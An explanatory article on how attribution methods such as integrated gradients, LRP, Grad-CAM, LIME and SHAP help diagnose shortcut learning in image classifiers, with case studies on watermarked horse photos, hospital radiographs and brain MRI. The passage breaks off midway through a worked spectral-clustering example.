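# Using attribution maps to diagnose why image classifiers do worse on test data than on training data

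## The accuracy gap and what an attribution map computes

An image classifier is a program that assigns an image to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "horse" or "pneumonia". Most current classifiers are neural networks, which are made of layers of simple arithmetic units. A training procedure adjusts the units' weights until the network's outputs match the labels on a collection of example images. A trained network usually does worse on images outside that collection. Sometimes the reason is an artefact, a trace of how the pictures were made or collected, such as a watermark or a scanner marking, that happened to go with one class.

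An attribution map, also called a saliency map or heatmap, is an image-sized array that scores how much each pixel or region contributed to a prediction. Practitioners use these maps to look for artefacts, reasoning that if a classifier depends on a watermark, its map should be bright over the watermark. How far that reasoning holds depends on which drop in accuracy needs explaining and on what the scores measure.

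### Two gaps and their causes

Accuracy is the share of images that a classifier gets right, and it depends on which images one counts. Training accuracy uses the images from which the network learned. A same-source test set consists of held-out images that someone collected in the same way as the training images, usually by splitting one collection at random before training. A new-source test set comes from another site, device or collection, where the artefacts of the first may be absent or may go with other classes. So there are two generalisation gaps, and the phrase means little until one names the held-out data:

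same-source gap = training accuracy − same-source test accuracy

new-source gap = training accuracy − new-source test accuracy

One cause of a gap is that the network fits the noise of individual training images. A network with enough weights can memorize the label of each image from details peculiar to it, which don't help with new images. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained standard networks on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes, after giving every training image a random label. A small version of the Inception network still reached 100% training accuracy, but its test accuracy was 9.78%, about the same as guessing. With the true labels and the same settings, it reached 100% in training and 85.75% on the test images. The same-source gap was therefore about 90 points with random labels and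 14 with true labels, at the same training accuracy.

That experiment involves no artefact. An attribution method would still return a normal-looking map for such a network, but the map would not reflect any feature shared across a class. *Memorization in image classification* (Attri and Guth, 2026) reports training 20 convolutional networks on the same random labels from different random starting weights. The networks came to agree almost perfectly on the training images. On unseen images they grew more confident but disagreed more with one another, which means that a memorising network's predictions on unseen images depend largely on its starting weights. Networks trained on the true labels disagreed little on either set.

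The other cause is shortcut learning, in which a model relies on a spurious feature instead of the features that define the class. Many training images share the spurious feature, and it predicts their label, but it has no stable connection with the class. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) separates the two causes by the tests each passes. A rule based on overfitted detail fails even on new images from the same source as the training data, while a shortcut works on those images and fails on images from a different source. The paper's example is a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new images with that layout but did no better than guessing when the shapes moved, because it had learned location.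 Shape would have fitted the training images equally well, and so would the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Testing on more images with the same layout could not have shown which of these rules the network had learned.

A test set from the same source as the training set hides a shortcut because a random split puts the artefact in both. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, point out that the validation images developers use to choose between models often contain the same correlation, so accuracy stays high through selection and evaluation and drops on deployment. In an older example from text, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, examined a classifier that separated newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity with 94% accuracy on held-out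 posts. The classifier used the word "Posting", which has nothing to do with either subject but appeared in 22% of the training examples, 99% of them in the atheism class.

Shortcut learning is also known as the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that Wilhelm von Osten exhibited in Germany in the early 1900s. Hans tapped out the answers to sums with a hoof, and in 1904 a commission found no trickery. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then varied the conditions. Hans got 50 of 56 answers right when the questioner was in view and 2 of 35 when not, because the horse was responding to small involuntary movements that questioners made as the taps approached the right number. Every ordinary exhibition had been a same-source test, and Pfungst's blinders supplied the new source. (One of the best-known cases among image classifiers, as it happens, concerns a copyright tag on photographs of horses.)

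*Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) describes how both causes can occur in one network. Once a spurious feature lets the network fit most training images confidently, those images barely change its weights, so it learns little about the features that define the class. It then overfits the few images on which the shortcut fails. Suppose a tag matches the label on 95% of the images in a two-class problem, and a network relies on the tag and memorises the exceptions. It scores 100% on the training images, 95% on new images from the same source, and 50% on images from a new source where the tag is random. The five-point gap looks like mild overfitting, and a developer who saw only that gap might well collect more images of the same kind, which would change very little.

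### A classifier with two features

A linear score is simple enough to follow by hand. Let the label y be +1 or −1, and let the classifier answer with the sign of

f = o + 3t

Here o stands for the object and equals the label on every image. The tag t equals the label in the training data, but on new-source images it is +1 or −1 at random.

| Images | Object o | Tag t | Score f | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
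| Training | y | y | 4y | 100% |
| Same-source test | y | y | 4y | 100% |
| New-source test, tag agrees (half) | y | y | 4y | 100% |
| New-source test, tag disagrees (half) | y | −y | −2y | 0% |

The same-source gap is zero, but new-source accuracy is 50%, so the new-source gap is 50 points. The formula includes the object with the correct sign, and the object alone would have been enough for perfect accuracy on both sources, but the tag outweighs it.

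In a linear model, the natural measure of a feature's contribution is its weight times its value. On a training image, the object contributes y and the tag contributes 3y, so the tag has 75% of the importance. These two contributions form an attribution map with two pixels. The map is appealing because it requires only the classifier and a single image, so it can highlight the tag before anyone has collected a test set from a new source.

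Brightness on an artefact is evidence that the score depends on it, but it does not measure the resulting loss of accuracy. With f = 3o + t, the tag still gets 25% of the attribution, down from 75%, yet there is no accuracy gap on any of the three sets. New-source accuracy is 50% with f = o + 1.01t and 100% with f = o + 0.99t, although the tag's share moves only from 50.2% to 49.7%, a difference no reader could see in a heatmap. The map also does not show which feature is spurious. Swapping the names "object" and "tag" leaves the arithmetic unchanged, so the reader has to know already that a tag does not make an image a picture of a horse.

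Accuracy on training data and on other data from the same source cannot distinguish f = o + 3t from f = 3o + t, and similar pairs occur in practice. *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (2026) reports two classifiers that both had strong accuracy on the same task but relied on different features, including quite different spurious ones.

The tag in this example is redundant, so it doesn't quite fit some formal definitions of a spurious feature. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) defines a spurious feature as one that carries information about the label in training that the core feature lacks, and carries none in deployment. The tag would not qualify, because the object already fixes the label. The classifier still fails on new images, which is a reason to prefer the looser definition given above. Trained networks behave much like this toy example.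 *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) reports an experiment in which a patch was pasted into a growing share of the dog images in a training set. As the share rose, accuracy fell on test dogs without the patch and on test ships with it.

### From weights to maps

A deep network has no single weight for each pixel, because the effect of one pixel depends on the others. Each attribution method therefore replaces "weight times input" with a different quantity. In the formulas below, s(x) is the network's score for one class on the image x, and the trained network stays fixed.

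The input gradient is the most direct substitute. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, approximate the score near the image by a linear function and take its slopes as the weights:

M(i, j) = the largest |∂s/∂x(i, j)| across the colour channels of pixel (i, j)

The gradient map uses the class's raw score, before the final step that turns all the scores into probabilities, since a probability can rise merely because another class's score fell. One backward pass through the network gives the whole map. A large value means that a slight change to the pixel would move the score a lot, not that the pixel contributed a lot to the score. In the tag example, the gradient is 1 for the object and 3 for the tag on every image, even one with no tag (t = 0). The gradient can also be zero for an input that did contribute, if the score has levelled off. *Axiomatic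 Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example h(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The output climbs from 0 to 1 between x = 0 and x = 2, yet the slope at x = 2 is zero, so x gets no credit. Similarly, if a tag has already made a network certain of its answer, the map may give the tag no credit.

Their remedy, integrated gradients, collects the slopes along the whole way from a baseline image x′ to the image x:

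IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂s(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In practice, a program blends the two images in 20 to 300 steps, averages the gradients, and multiplies by the change in each pixel. The results should add up to s(x) − s(x′), so the user can check whether the steps were fine enough. The main difficulty is choosing the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend an image with a near-zero score and no signal of its own, typically a black one. But because the formula multiplies by the change in each pixel, any pixel that equals its baseline value gets exactly zero. With a black baseline, the pixels of a black scanner marking therefore get zero attribution, however much the score depends on them.

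The 2017 paper also argued that this method is the only one in its family that satisfies a short list of desirable properties. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) notes that others later found counterexamples to these uniqueness claims, and it proves uniqueness under four other sets of conditions. Such proofs support the method's internal logic, but they don't address the choice of baseline, which can hide an artefact.

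Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the output and shares the score out backwards. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, set the relevance of the output unit equal to the score. Each unit j then hands its relevance Rⱼ down to the units that feed it, in proportion to what each put in. If unit i has the value xᵢ and the connection has the weight wᵢⱼ, its contribution is zᵢⱼ = xᵢwᵢⱼ. The total zⱼ is the sum of these contributions plus a constant, the bias. The epsilon rule is

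relevance passed from j to i = Rⱼ × zᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε) when zⱼ ≥ 0, and Rⱼ × zᵢⱼ / (zⱼ − ε) when zⱼ < 0

Unit i sums the relevance it receives from the layer above, and the process repeats down to the pixels. The constant ε keeps the fraction from becoming very large when contributions nearly cancel. Ideally, each layer's relevance sums to the score, but the biases and ε absorb some of it. In the tag example, with y = 1 and ε = 1, the tag receives 2.4 and the object 0.8 out of a score of 4. ε absorbs the other 0.8, and the ratio of tag to object relevance is still three to one.

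Bach and colleagues consider it an advantage that LRP needs no second image as a baseline. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat LRP as equivalent to a related method with every unit's reference value set to zero, so arguably LRP does have a baseline, but the user cannot choose it. A more serious objection, from Sundararajan and colleagues, is that two networks can compute the same output for every input and still receive different LRP maps, because the rule depends on the network's internal wiring. The two networks have the same accuracy on every test set, so the difference between their maps cannot explain any accuracy gap.

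Grad-CAM works on a coarser grid. A convolutional network holds stacks of feature maps, small grids that record where in the image some learned pattern occurs. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, take the last convolutional layer, average the gradient of the class score over each feature map Aₖ to get one weight per map, and add the weighted maps:

aₖ = (1/Z) × Σ ∂s/∂Aₖ(i, j), summed over all Z cells of the grid

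L = ReLU(Σₖ aₖAₖ)

For VGG, a standard network of the time, L is a 14 × 14 grid that software stretches to the size of the image. On an image 224 pixels wide, each cell spans 16 pixels, so a small tag blurs into its surroundings. The ReLU removes regions that count against the class. If the tag outweighed the object in a new-source image and led to a wrong answer, a map for that answer would show the tag but not the object. The reader would see where the error came from but miss that evidence for the right answer was also present. The user chooses the layer, and Selvaraju and colleagues found that in ResNets, a very deep type of network, maps from shallower layers discriminated much less between classes.

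Occlusion uses no gradients. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across an image and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. Written for the score and a patch p:

M(p) = s(x) − s(x with p covered)

"Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks" used a grey square to cover parts of an image and test whether a network locates the object or relies on the context, which is close to the question about shortcuts. In one photograph, covering the dog's face lowered the probability of "pomeranian", and the top answer became "tennis ball", the other object in the picture. The patch's size and fill both affect the result, and a score may fall simply because the training images contained no grey squares. The conclusion also depends on whether one records the score or only the predicted class. In the tag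 example, for y = 1, covering the tag (t = 0) lowers the score from 4 to 1, and covering the object lowers it from 4 to 3. The predicted class stays correct both times, so recording only the class would suggest that neither feature mattered.

LIME, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, covers many pieces at once. It divides the image into superpixels (connected patches of similar pixels), greys out random selections of them, runs the classifier on each altered image z, and fits a small linear model g to the scores. The fit minimises

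Σ π(z) × (s(z) − g(z′))², with π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²)

where z′ lists which superpixels are present, D is a distance between images, and π gives more weight to images close to the original. The user sets σ and caps the number of superpixels in the answer at K. With K = 1, the tag example would yield the tag and omit the object. Ribeiro and colleagues name a blind spot themselves: if a model calls every sepia-toned picture "retro", no list of present and absent superpixels can express the reason. An overall colour cast from one hospital's scanner would be an artefact of that sort.

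SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee, rests on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. It adds the features one at a time in every possible order, notes how much each changes the expected score on arrival, and averages:

φᵢ = Σ (|G|! × (M − |G| − 1)! / M!) × (v(G ∪ {i}) − v(G))

The sum runs over all feature groups G that don't include i, M is the number of features, and v(G) is the expected score when only the features in G are known. The number of groups doubles with each added feature, so software has to approximate the sum. Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME's regression produces these values when a particular weighting replaces π.

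The attributions depend heavily on how v fills in the unknown features. The usual way to simplify the computation is to treat features as independent. For a linear model with equally common classes, this again gives weight times input, which is 3y for the tag and y for the object. Lundberg and Lee's definition, however, takes the expectation given the known features. In the training data, the tag and the object each determine the other, so knowing either one fixes f at 4y, and each feature receives 2y. The tag's share drops from 75% to 50%. The same calculation gives the tag half the credit even for a classifier with f = o, which ignores the tag. Searches for shortcuts usually involve such correlated features, because artefacts by definition go together with the class in the training data.

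Attribution methods can disagree even when they use the same baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the smaller of two numbers, min(x₁, x₂), at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3, with a baseline of zero for both. Integrated gradients assigns the whole output to x₁, while the Shapley value splits it evenly between the two inputs. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either result somewhat subjective. For a network that outputs "horse" only when it detects both a tag and a horse-like outline, the two methods could produce equally defensible maps, one of which barely marks the tag.

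| Method | Question | Held fixed | Choices |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Input gradient | Which pixels would move the score most if they changed slightly? | The other pixels, at their present values | Score or probability; how to merge colour channels |
| Integrated gradients | How much of the score difference from the baseline belongs to each pixel? | The straight path between the two images | Baseline; number of steps |
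| LRP, epsilon rule | How does the score divide when units pass it back in proportion to their inputs? | The unit values that this image produces | ε; a rule for each layer |
| Grad-CAM | Where are the learned patterns that raise the class score? | Everything below the chosen layer | Layer; class |
| Occlusion | How far does the score fall without this patch? | The rest of the image | Patch size; spacing; filling |
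| LIME | Which few regions best predict the score as regions come and go? | The division into regions | Superpixels; filling; K; σ |
| SHAP | What does each feature add, averaged over all orders? | The rule for filling in unknown features | That rule; grouping of pixels; number of samples |

### From a gap to a tested cause

Using attribution maps for diagnosis assumes that when a model generalises badly because of spurious features, a person can see this in a map. Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) state this assumption in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*. They believed it when they began their study and doubted it by the end. The assumption has four steps, and each can fail separately.

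The diagnosis starts with an accuracy gap, preferably on test data from a new source, because a gap on data from the same source as the training set could at least as easily come from memorisation as from spurious features. The classifier should also be reasonably good. *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* notes that the errors of weak models often come from underfitting or from confusion between similar classes, which makes looking for spurious features less meaningful.

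An attribution map is useful only to the extent that it is faithful, meaning that it reflects what the model uses rather than what a person expects it to use.

The map shows only a location, so the reader then has to infer which feature there is the suspected one. A bright corner might mean the tag, the tag's colour or the plain background behind it. It might even mark a suppressor, a feature that carries no information about the label by itself but helps the model remove noise from another feature.

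The last step is a test that could prove the suspicion wrong. For f = o + 3t, if the tag decides the answer, swapping in the other class's tag will change the score from 4y to −2y and reverse the answer, while swapping the object will only reduce it to 2y and leave the answer unchanged. With a real network nobody has the formula, so we have to rely on the result of the swap. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) uses attribution maps in this last step too, to accept or reject a shortcut hypothesis across a whole dataset, even for cues that people cannot see.

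## Cases in which maps exposed reliance on artefacts

### A copyright tag on horse photographs

The copyright tag on horse photographs comes from PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs with labels for twenty kinds of object. In *Analyzing Classifiers* (2016), Lapuschkin, Binder and colleagues compared two classifiers on its test images. One used Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarises how an image's small patches differ from typical patches and passes the summary to a linear classifier. The other was a pretrained deep network that they fine-tuned on PASCAL images. They scored both by average precision, which reaches 100 when a classifier ranks every image containing the object above every image without it. The network averaged about 72 over the twenty classes and the Fisher model about 60, but on horses they were almost level, at 81.60 and 80.45.

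To find out why, they extended LRP to Fisher vectors. They first checked the maps by adding random noise to one region after another. The Fisher model's score fell faster when they started with the most relevant regions than when they went in random order. On a photograph of a horse, the network's relevance lay on the animal, while nearly all of the Fisher model's relevance lay in the bottom-left corner, which contained a small copyright tag. The average heatmap over a sample of horse images was bright in the same corner. When they erased the tag, the Fisher model's map changed completely, while the network's map hardly changed.

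In *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) edited more images. Cutting the tag out of horse photographs considerably weakened the Fisher model's decision but barely changed the network's. Pasting a tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the Fisher model's answer from "car" to "horse". The Ferrari test is better evidence than the map that the Fisher model relied on the tag, because a watermark might light up on a map merely because it stands out from its surroundings. A 2026 challenge to the watermark explanation is based on this possibility.

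The Fisher model's reliance on the tags did not lower its test accuracy, because the test photographs came from the same collection as the training photographs and carried the same tags. The map revealed this weakness even though nobody had measured a gap between training and test accuracy.

It is less clear how large a gap the tag would cause on new photographs. Only about a fifth of the horse images carried a tag, so the classifier must have ranked most of the others by something else, and clustering the maps did find groups centred on horse and rider and on wooden hurdles. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore seem to have overstated the problem when they predicted in the 2019 paper that the classifier would probably fail to detect horses in real-world data.

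The boat class raised a similar doubt. Here the network's relevance lay mostly on the boat, and the Fisher model's lay on the water below it. Water is not an artefact in the way a tag is, since boats do float, but a classifier that detects water should do badly on a boat in a shed. To measure such reliance across classes, Lapuschkin and colleagues defined the outside-inside relevance ratio, using the boxes that annotators had drawn around each object:

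μ = (mean relevance of pixels outside the box) / (mean relevance of pixels inside the box)

| Class | Average precision, Fisher | Average precision, network | μ, Fisher | μ, network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Boat | 70.88 | 77.20 | 1.08 | 0.28 |
| Aeroplane | 79.08 | 88.08 | 0.70 | 0.09 |
| Chair | 51.92 | 51.04 | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| Horse | 80.45 | 81.60 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Sheep | 49.58 | 74.04 | 0.25 | 0.13 |

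For boats, the average pixel outside the box counted for slightly more in the Fisher model than the average pixel inside it. Seven classes had a higher outside-to-inside ratio than horses, so anyone screening classes by this ratio would probably have missed the tag. A tag covers few pixels and most horse images had none, so averaging dilutes its effect. A low ratio doesn't prove that a classifier is sound either. For sheep, the Fisher model's relevance fell on the wool texture and not the animal's outline, but wool lies inside the box, so this doesn't raise the ratio. The box around a slim object at an angle, such as an aeroplane taking off, also contains a lot of sky, and relevance on that sky counts as inside.

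### Chest radiographs from several hospitals

Problems with chest radiograph classifiers have often first appeared as a gap in performance. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 radiographs from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a group of hospitals in Indiana. The researchers trained a neural network on pooled images from the first two sources. Its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random image with pneumonia above a random image without, was 0.931 on held-out images from those two sources and 0.815 on images from Indiana. Both figures come from images not used in training, so ordinary overfitting is unlikely to explain the difference.

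Splitting the same-source test set by hospital explains much of it. The same network reached only 0.805 on Mount Sinai's images and 0.733 on the NIH's. Pooling them raised the score because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images had a pneumonia label, against 1.2% at the NIH, so a network that recognises the hospital has already done much of the ranking. A rule that ignored the image and ranked patients by hospital alone achieved 0.861. Indiana's 0.815 is in fact no worse than either single-hospital figure, which suggests that the gap came more from an inflated score on the pooled images than from a collapse at the new site. (With just 39 pneumonia cases, the Indiana estimate is also imprecise: its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.745 to 0.885.)

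The attribution maps in this study come from a separate network, which Zech and colleagues trained to identify the hospital each image came from. It was right on 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images and 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai. They divided each image into a 7 × 7 grid and computed how strongly each cell indicated the NIH. The corners contributed most, and in individual images the maps highlighted a metal token that technicians place in the picture to mark left or right. But in a sample of 100 NIH images, an average of 35.7 of the 49 cells were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty, so covering the token would have had little effect.

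Those maps show that the hospital is easy to identify from a radiograph, and from which regions, but they can't show that the pneumonia network used that information. To test whether it did, the team built five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with the overall pneumonia rate fixed at 5%. When both hospitals had the same rate, a newly trained network scored 0.739 on images from those hospitals and 0.732 on Indiana's. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the scores were 0.899 and 0.641. The more strongly the hospital predicted pneumonia, the better the network did on images from the same two hospitals and the worse it did on Indiana's. This experiment, which used no maps, provides most of the evidence that the network relied on the hospital.

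Many classifiers built during the pandemic had the same weakness. *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, an article in Physics World, covered an audit that asked whether they used signs of disease or irrelevant marks such as arrows. Dhont, Wolfs and Verhaegen (2022), in *Automatic coronavirus disease 2019 diagnosis based on chest radiography and deep learning*, examined five networks on a popular dataset that took all its negative images from one repository and its positive images from five others. Precision (the share of positive answers that were correct) was at least 0.96 on test images from the same sources, but 0.55 to 0.61 on images from Spanish hospitals. They then built training sets that took each class from a different source, and swapped the sources for testing. In one direction of the swap, the networks found only 4% to 8% of the COVID-19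 cases, far fewer than guessing would have found.

Dhont and colleagues made their maps with XRAI, a version of integrated gradients that scores whole regions. The brightest regions often lay outside the lungs, frequently where radiographs carry printed text. To test whether the networks were relying on the text, they blacked out everything except the lungs and trained again. Same-source precision stayed between 0.95 and 0.98, and the gap on the Spanish images remained. They concluded that the bias came from overall differences in contrast or noise rather than from text. That may be right, but the second networks were trained without the text, so the result shows only that a network can do without it. The first networks may still have used it. Blacking out the background also leaves the outline of the lungs, which is another possible cue.

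Harkness, Frangi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays*, trained ten published designs on 20,515 radiographs from 25 British hospitals. The best had an AUC of 0.75 on held-out images from the same database, 0.78 at a hospital trust in Leeds that had supplied no training images, and 0.71 at a hospital in Granada. Its maps marked plausible areas of the lower lungs, but also monitor wires, tubes and annotations. Some maps were bright along the edge of the heart, which looks different depending on whether the X-rays pass through the patient from front to back or from back to front. Hospitals take front-to-back images of patients too ill to stand in position, and these made up 83% of the positive training images and 65% of the negative ones.

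Every image from Granada was taken back to front. A network that took the front-to-back view as a sign of COVID-19 would miss cases there, and the best network did find a smaller share of cases in Granada (30%) than in Leeds (65%). The drop is hard to interpret, because the two datasets define a case differently. In the British data, an image was positive if the patient had a positive test between 14 days before it and 28 days after, whereas in the Granada data the test had to be within 24 hours of the image. A drop in performance on data from a new source can therefore come from a change in the labels, which no attribution map would reveal. Cropping the images to the lungs did not help overall. The three best networks did slightly worse in Leeds, and two of them did slightly better in Granada.

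### Brain scans

In *Clever Hans effect found in a widely used brain tumour MRI dataset*, Wallis and Buvat (2022) removed all information about the tumour itself and showed that a classifier could still identify the tumour type with high accuracy. They propose that the bias entered when radiologists chose which two-dimensional slices of each scan to include, and they found no earlier paper on the dataset that mentioned it. This kind of artefact would be hard to diagnose from an attribution map. If the slice's position within the head reveals the tumour type, the cue is spread over the whole image, and a map that highlighted healthy tissue would not show why that tissue mattered.

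Before analysing an MRI scan, researchers often use software to erase everything except the brain, a step called skull-stripping. In *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification*, Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues (2025) trained three-dimensional networks on 990 scans from people with Alzheimer's disease and 990 from healthy people of similar age and sex. Average test accuracy was 71.1% on scans with the skull and 81.6% on stripped scans. LRP maps for the stripped scans concentrated on the contour of the brain. The researchers then reduced each scan to pure black and white, which removes the contrast between grey and white matter. The networks still classified stripped scans with 78.1% to 81.6% accuracy, depending on the threshold, so their accuracy scarcely depended on that contrast.

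The contour may not be an artefact, because Alzheimer's disease shrinks the brain and the brain's outline therefore carries real information about the disease. Tinauer and colleagues describe the cues as only potentially unintended. *An unexpected confounder* (Wargnier Dauchelle, Grenier and Sdika, 2024) had already raised brain shape as a possible confounder in classifying MRI scans. The map and the black-and-white images show that shape was enough for the classification. Testing the same networks on scans that a different program had skull-stripped would help show how much of that shape came from the software and how much from the disease.

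### Pretrained models

In all the cases so far, the researchers trained a classifier on labelled images and then looked for shortcuts in it. Many developers now start from a foundation model, a large network that someone else has trained on a general task, usually without class labels. The model turns each image into a list of numbers, and the developer trains a small classifier on those numbers. An artefact that dominates the list can affect every classifier built on the model.

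Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, looked for such artefacts, and *Nature Machine Intelligence* published their study in 2025 as *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models*. The figures here are from the 2024 preprint. An unsupervised model has no class score to explain, so they explained similarity instead. If Φₖ(x) is the k-th number that the model computes for image x, then the similarity of two images and its explanation are

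similarity = Σₖ Φₖ(x) × Φₖ(x′)

BiLRP = Σₖ LRP(Φₖ(x)) ⊗ LRP(Φₖ(x′))

The symbol ⊗ means multiplying the relevance of each pixel in one image by the relevance of each pixel in the other, which gives a score for each such pair.

A COVID-19 classifier built on PubMedCLIP, an existing model trained on medical images and their captions, reached 88.6% accuracy, averaged over the two classes. It classified every image from an NIH collection correctly, but on a more varied collection it wrongly flagged 40% of the images from patients without COVID-19. BiLRP attributed the similarity between pairs of COVID-19 images mainly to text printed on both radiographs. CLIP, the general model from which PubMedCLIP derives, matched two photographs of garbage trucks through a logo in the corner. SimCLR and Barlow Twins, which had learned from images without captions, relied on the truck itself. But CLIP, SimCLR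 and Barlow Twins all matched photographs of fish through the people in them.

The researchers then tested classifiers built on each model, along with an ordinary supervised network. They put a logo on every truck image, so that it no longer pointed to any one class, and they kept only those fish images that contained people. Accuracy in per cent was as follows:

| Model | Trucks, original | Trucks, all with logo | Fish, original | Fish, all with people |
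| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLIP | 85.0 | 80.5 | 86.5 | 83.8 |
| CLIP without text features | 85.2 | 85.0 | | |
| SimCLR | 74.8 | 74.5 | 82.2 | 78.6 |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2 | 80.2 | 83.1 | 75.6 |
| Supervised | 83.8 | 83.2 | 86.2 | 84.2 |

The evidence for the truck result is unusually complete. The maps suggested that CLIP used the logo and the other models did not, the edit lowered CLIP's accuracy and barely changed theirs, and removing the CLIP features that respond most to text recovered the lost accuracy. The fish result is weaker because the supervised network also lost two points. Pictures with people in them may be harder to classify, which would explain part of the other networks' drop.

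Kauffmann and colleagues also examined a detector of manufacturing defects that scores a product image by its distance from images of sound products. A reader who saw only its pixel maps could easily have approved it, because much of the relevance lay on the defect, with some scattered over the background. When they divided the relevance by spatial frequency as well as by position, they found that the background part came mostly from very fine detail. They then switched to a better method of shrinking the images, which smooths such detail away, and the share of defects that the detector missed rose from 4% to 26%. Adding a blur at the detector's input made its performance nearly the same under both methods.

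### How much the published cases can establish

The horse tag, the logo and the metal token were certainly in the images, and the edits to the tag and the logo make it very likely that the models depended on those two. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (Pahde et al., 2025) found similar reliance on artefacts in vision transformers as well as in older convolutional networks, using four medical datasets.

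Such reports don't show how often maps expose reliance on an artefact or raise false alarms, because researchers rarely write papers about maps that looked normal or suspicions that proved groundless. Suppose researchers inspect the maps of 100 classifiers, 20 of which depend on an artefact. If the maps expose 8 of the 20, look normal for the other 12 and raise groundless suspicions about 30 sound classifiers, the result will probably be 8 published cases. If only 8 of the 100 depend on an artefact and the maps expose exactly those, the result will probably also be 8 published cases.

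Some overlooked artefacts have been found by accident. In the 2019 PASCAL study, people looked through maps for all twenty classes without noticing that the deep network used the padding at the edges of aeroplane images. Only clustering the maps revealed this. At Mount Sinai, a network told inpatient from emergency radiographs without error, and Zech and colleagues had to go through the images by hand to discover that the emergency department's scans were stored with inverted colours.

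False alarms, where a map wrongly suggests that a network relies on an artefact, are harder to recognise. The networks that Dhont and colleagues trained on the Spanish images alone also had bright regions outside the lungs, yet their modest accuracy held up fairly well on the other dataset. The maps may have been misleading, or both datasets may have shared a shortcut. *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020), a forerunner of Kauffmann's study, comes closer to a systematic count. It compares maps with pixel-by-pixel outlines of the true anomalies and reports that every detector it covers relied on the wrong features at least some of the time. But the count depends on the maps being correct, so it cannot show how often they are wrong.

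## Searching whole datasets for recurring artefacts

People who read maps one at a time can easily miss an artefact, as they missed the aeroplane padding. About a fifth of the horse photographs carried a tag, so someone who read ten randomly chosen horse maps had an 11% chance of seeing no tag. If an artefact appears on 1% of a class's images, someone who reads a hundred maps still has a 37% chance of missing it. ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, has roughly 1,300 training images per class. Reading a hundred maps for each class, at ten seconds a map, would take about 280 hours.

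Seeing an artefact in one map may not be enough to recognise it, since a single bright corner looks like noise until it turns up again. Normal-looking maps are also weak evidence that a network ignores an artefact because, as Delzer and Bender point out, a network that relies on one can still produce sensible maps for images that lack it. Several methods therefore compare the maps of a whole dataset by computer and leave people a few groups or regions to judge.

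### Clustering the maps of one class

Spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced in 2019, groups attribution maps by similarity. The premise is that a network which recognises some horses by their outline and others by a tag will produce two kinds of map.

1. Compute an LRP map for every image of the class.
2. Shrink the maps to one small common size, which speeds up the later steps and makes the statistics more manageable.
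3. Build a similarity graph, in which each map is a point and the strength of each link is the similarity of two maps.
4. Compute the graph's eigenvalues and look for a large jump between one value and the next, the eigengap. Its position suggests how many groups there are.
5. Cluster the maps.
6. Look at images and maps from each cluster and decide whether the shared feature belongs to the class.

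In the version that Delzer and Bender describe, two maps hᵢ and hⱼ have the similarity

sᵢⱼ = exp(−‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² / 2σ²)

if one is among the other's nearest neighbours, and zero otherwise. The user sets σ, which controls how fast similarity falls with distance. These numbers form a matrix S. With D as the diagonal matrix of each map's total similarity to the others, the program computes the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of

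L = I − D⁻¹S

The smallest eigenvalue is always zero, and each further eigenvalue close to zero indicates another group with few links to the rest. For example, suppose two maps are bright on a tag and two are bright on a horse. The similarity is 1 within each pair and e between the pairs, ignoring each map's similarity to itself.

| e | Eigenvalues of L | Largest jump | Groups suggested |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
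| 0 | 0, 0, 2, 2 | after the second | 2 |
| 0.05 | 0, 0.18, 1.91, 1.91 | after the second | 2 |
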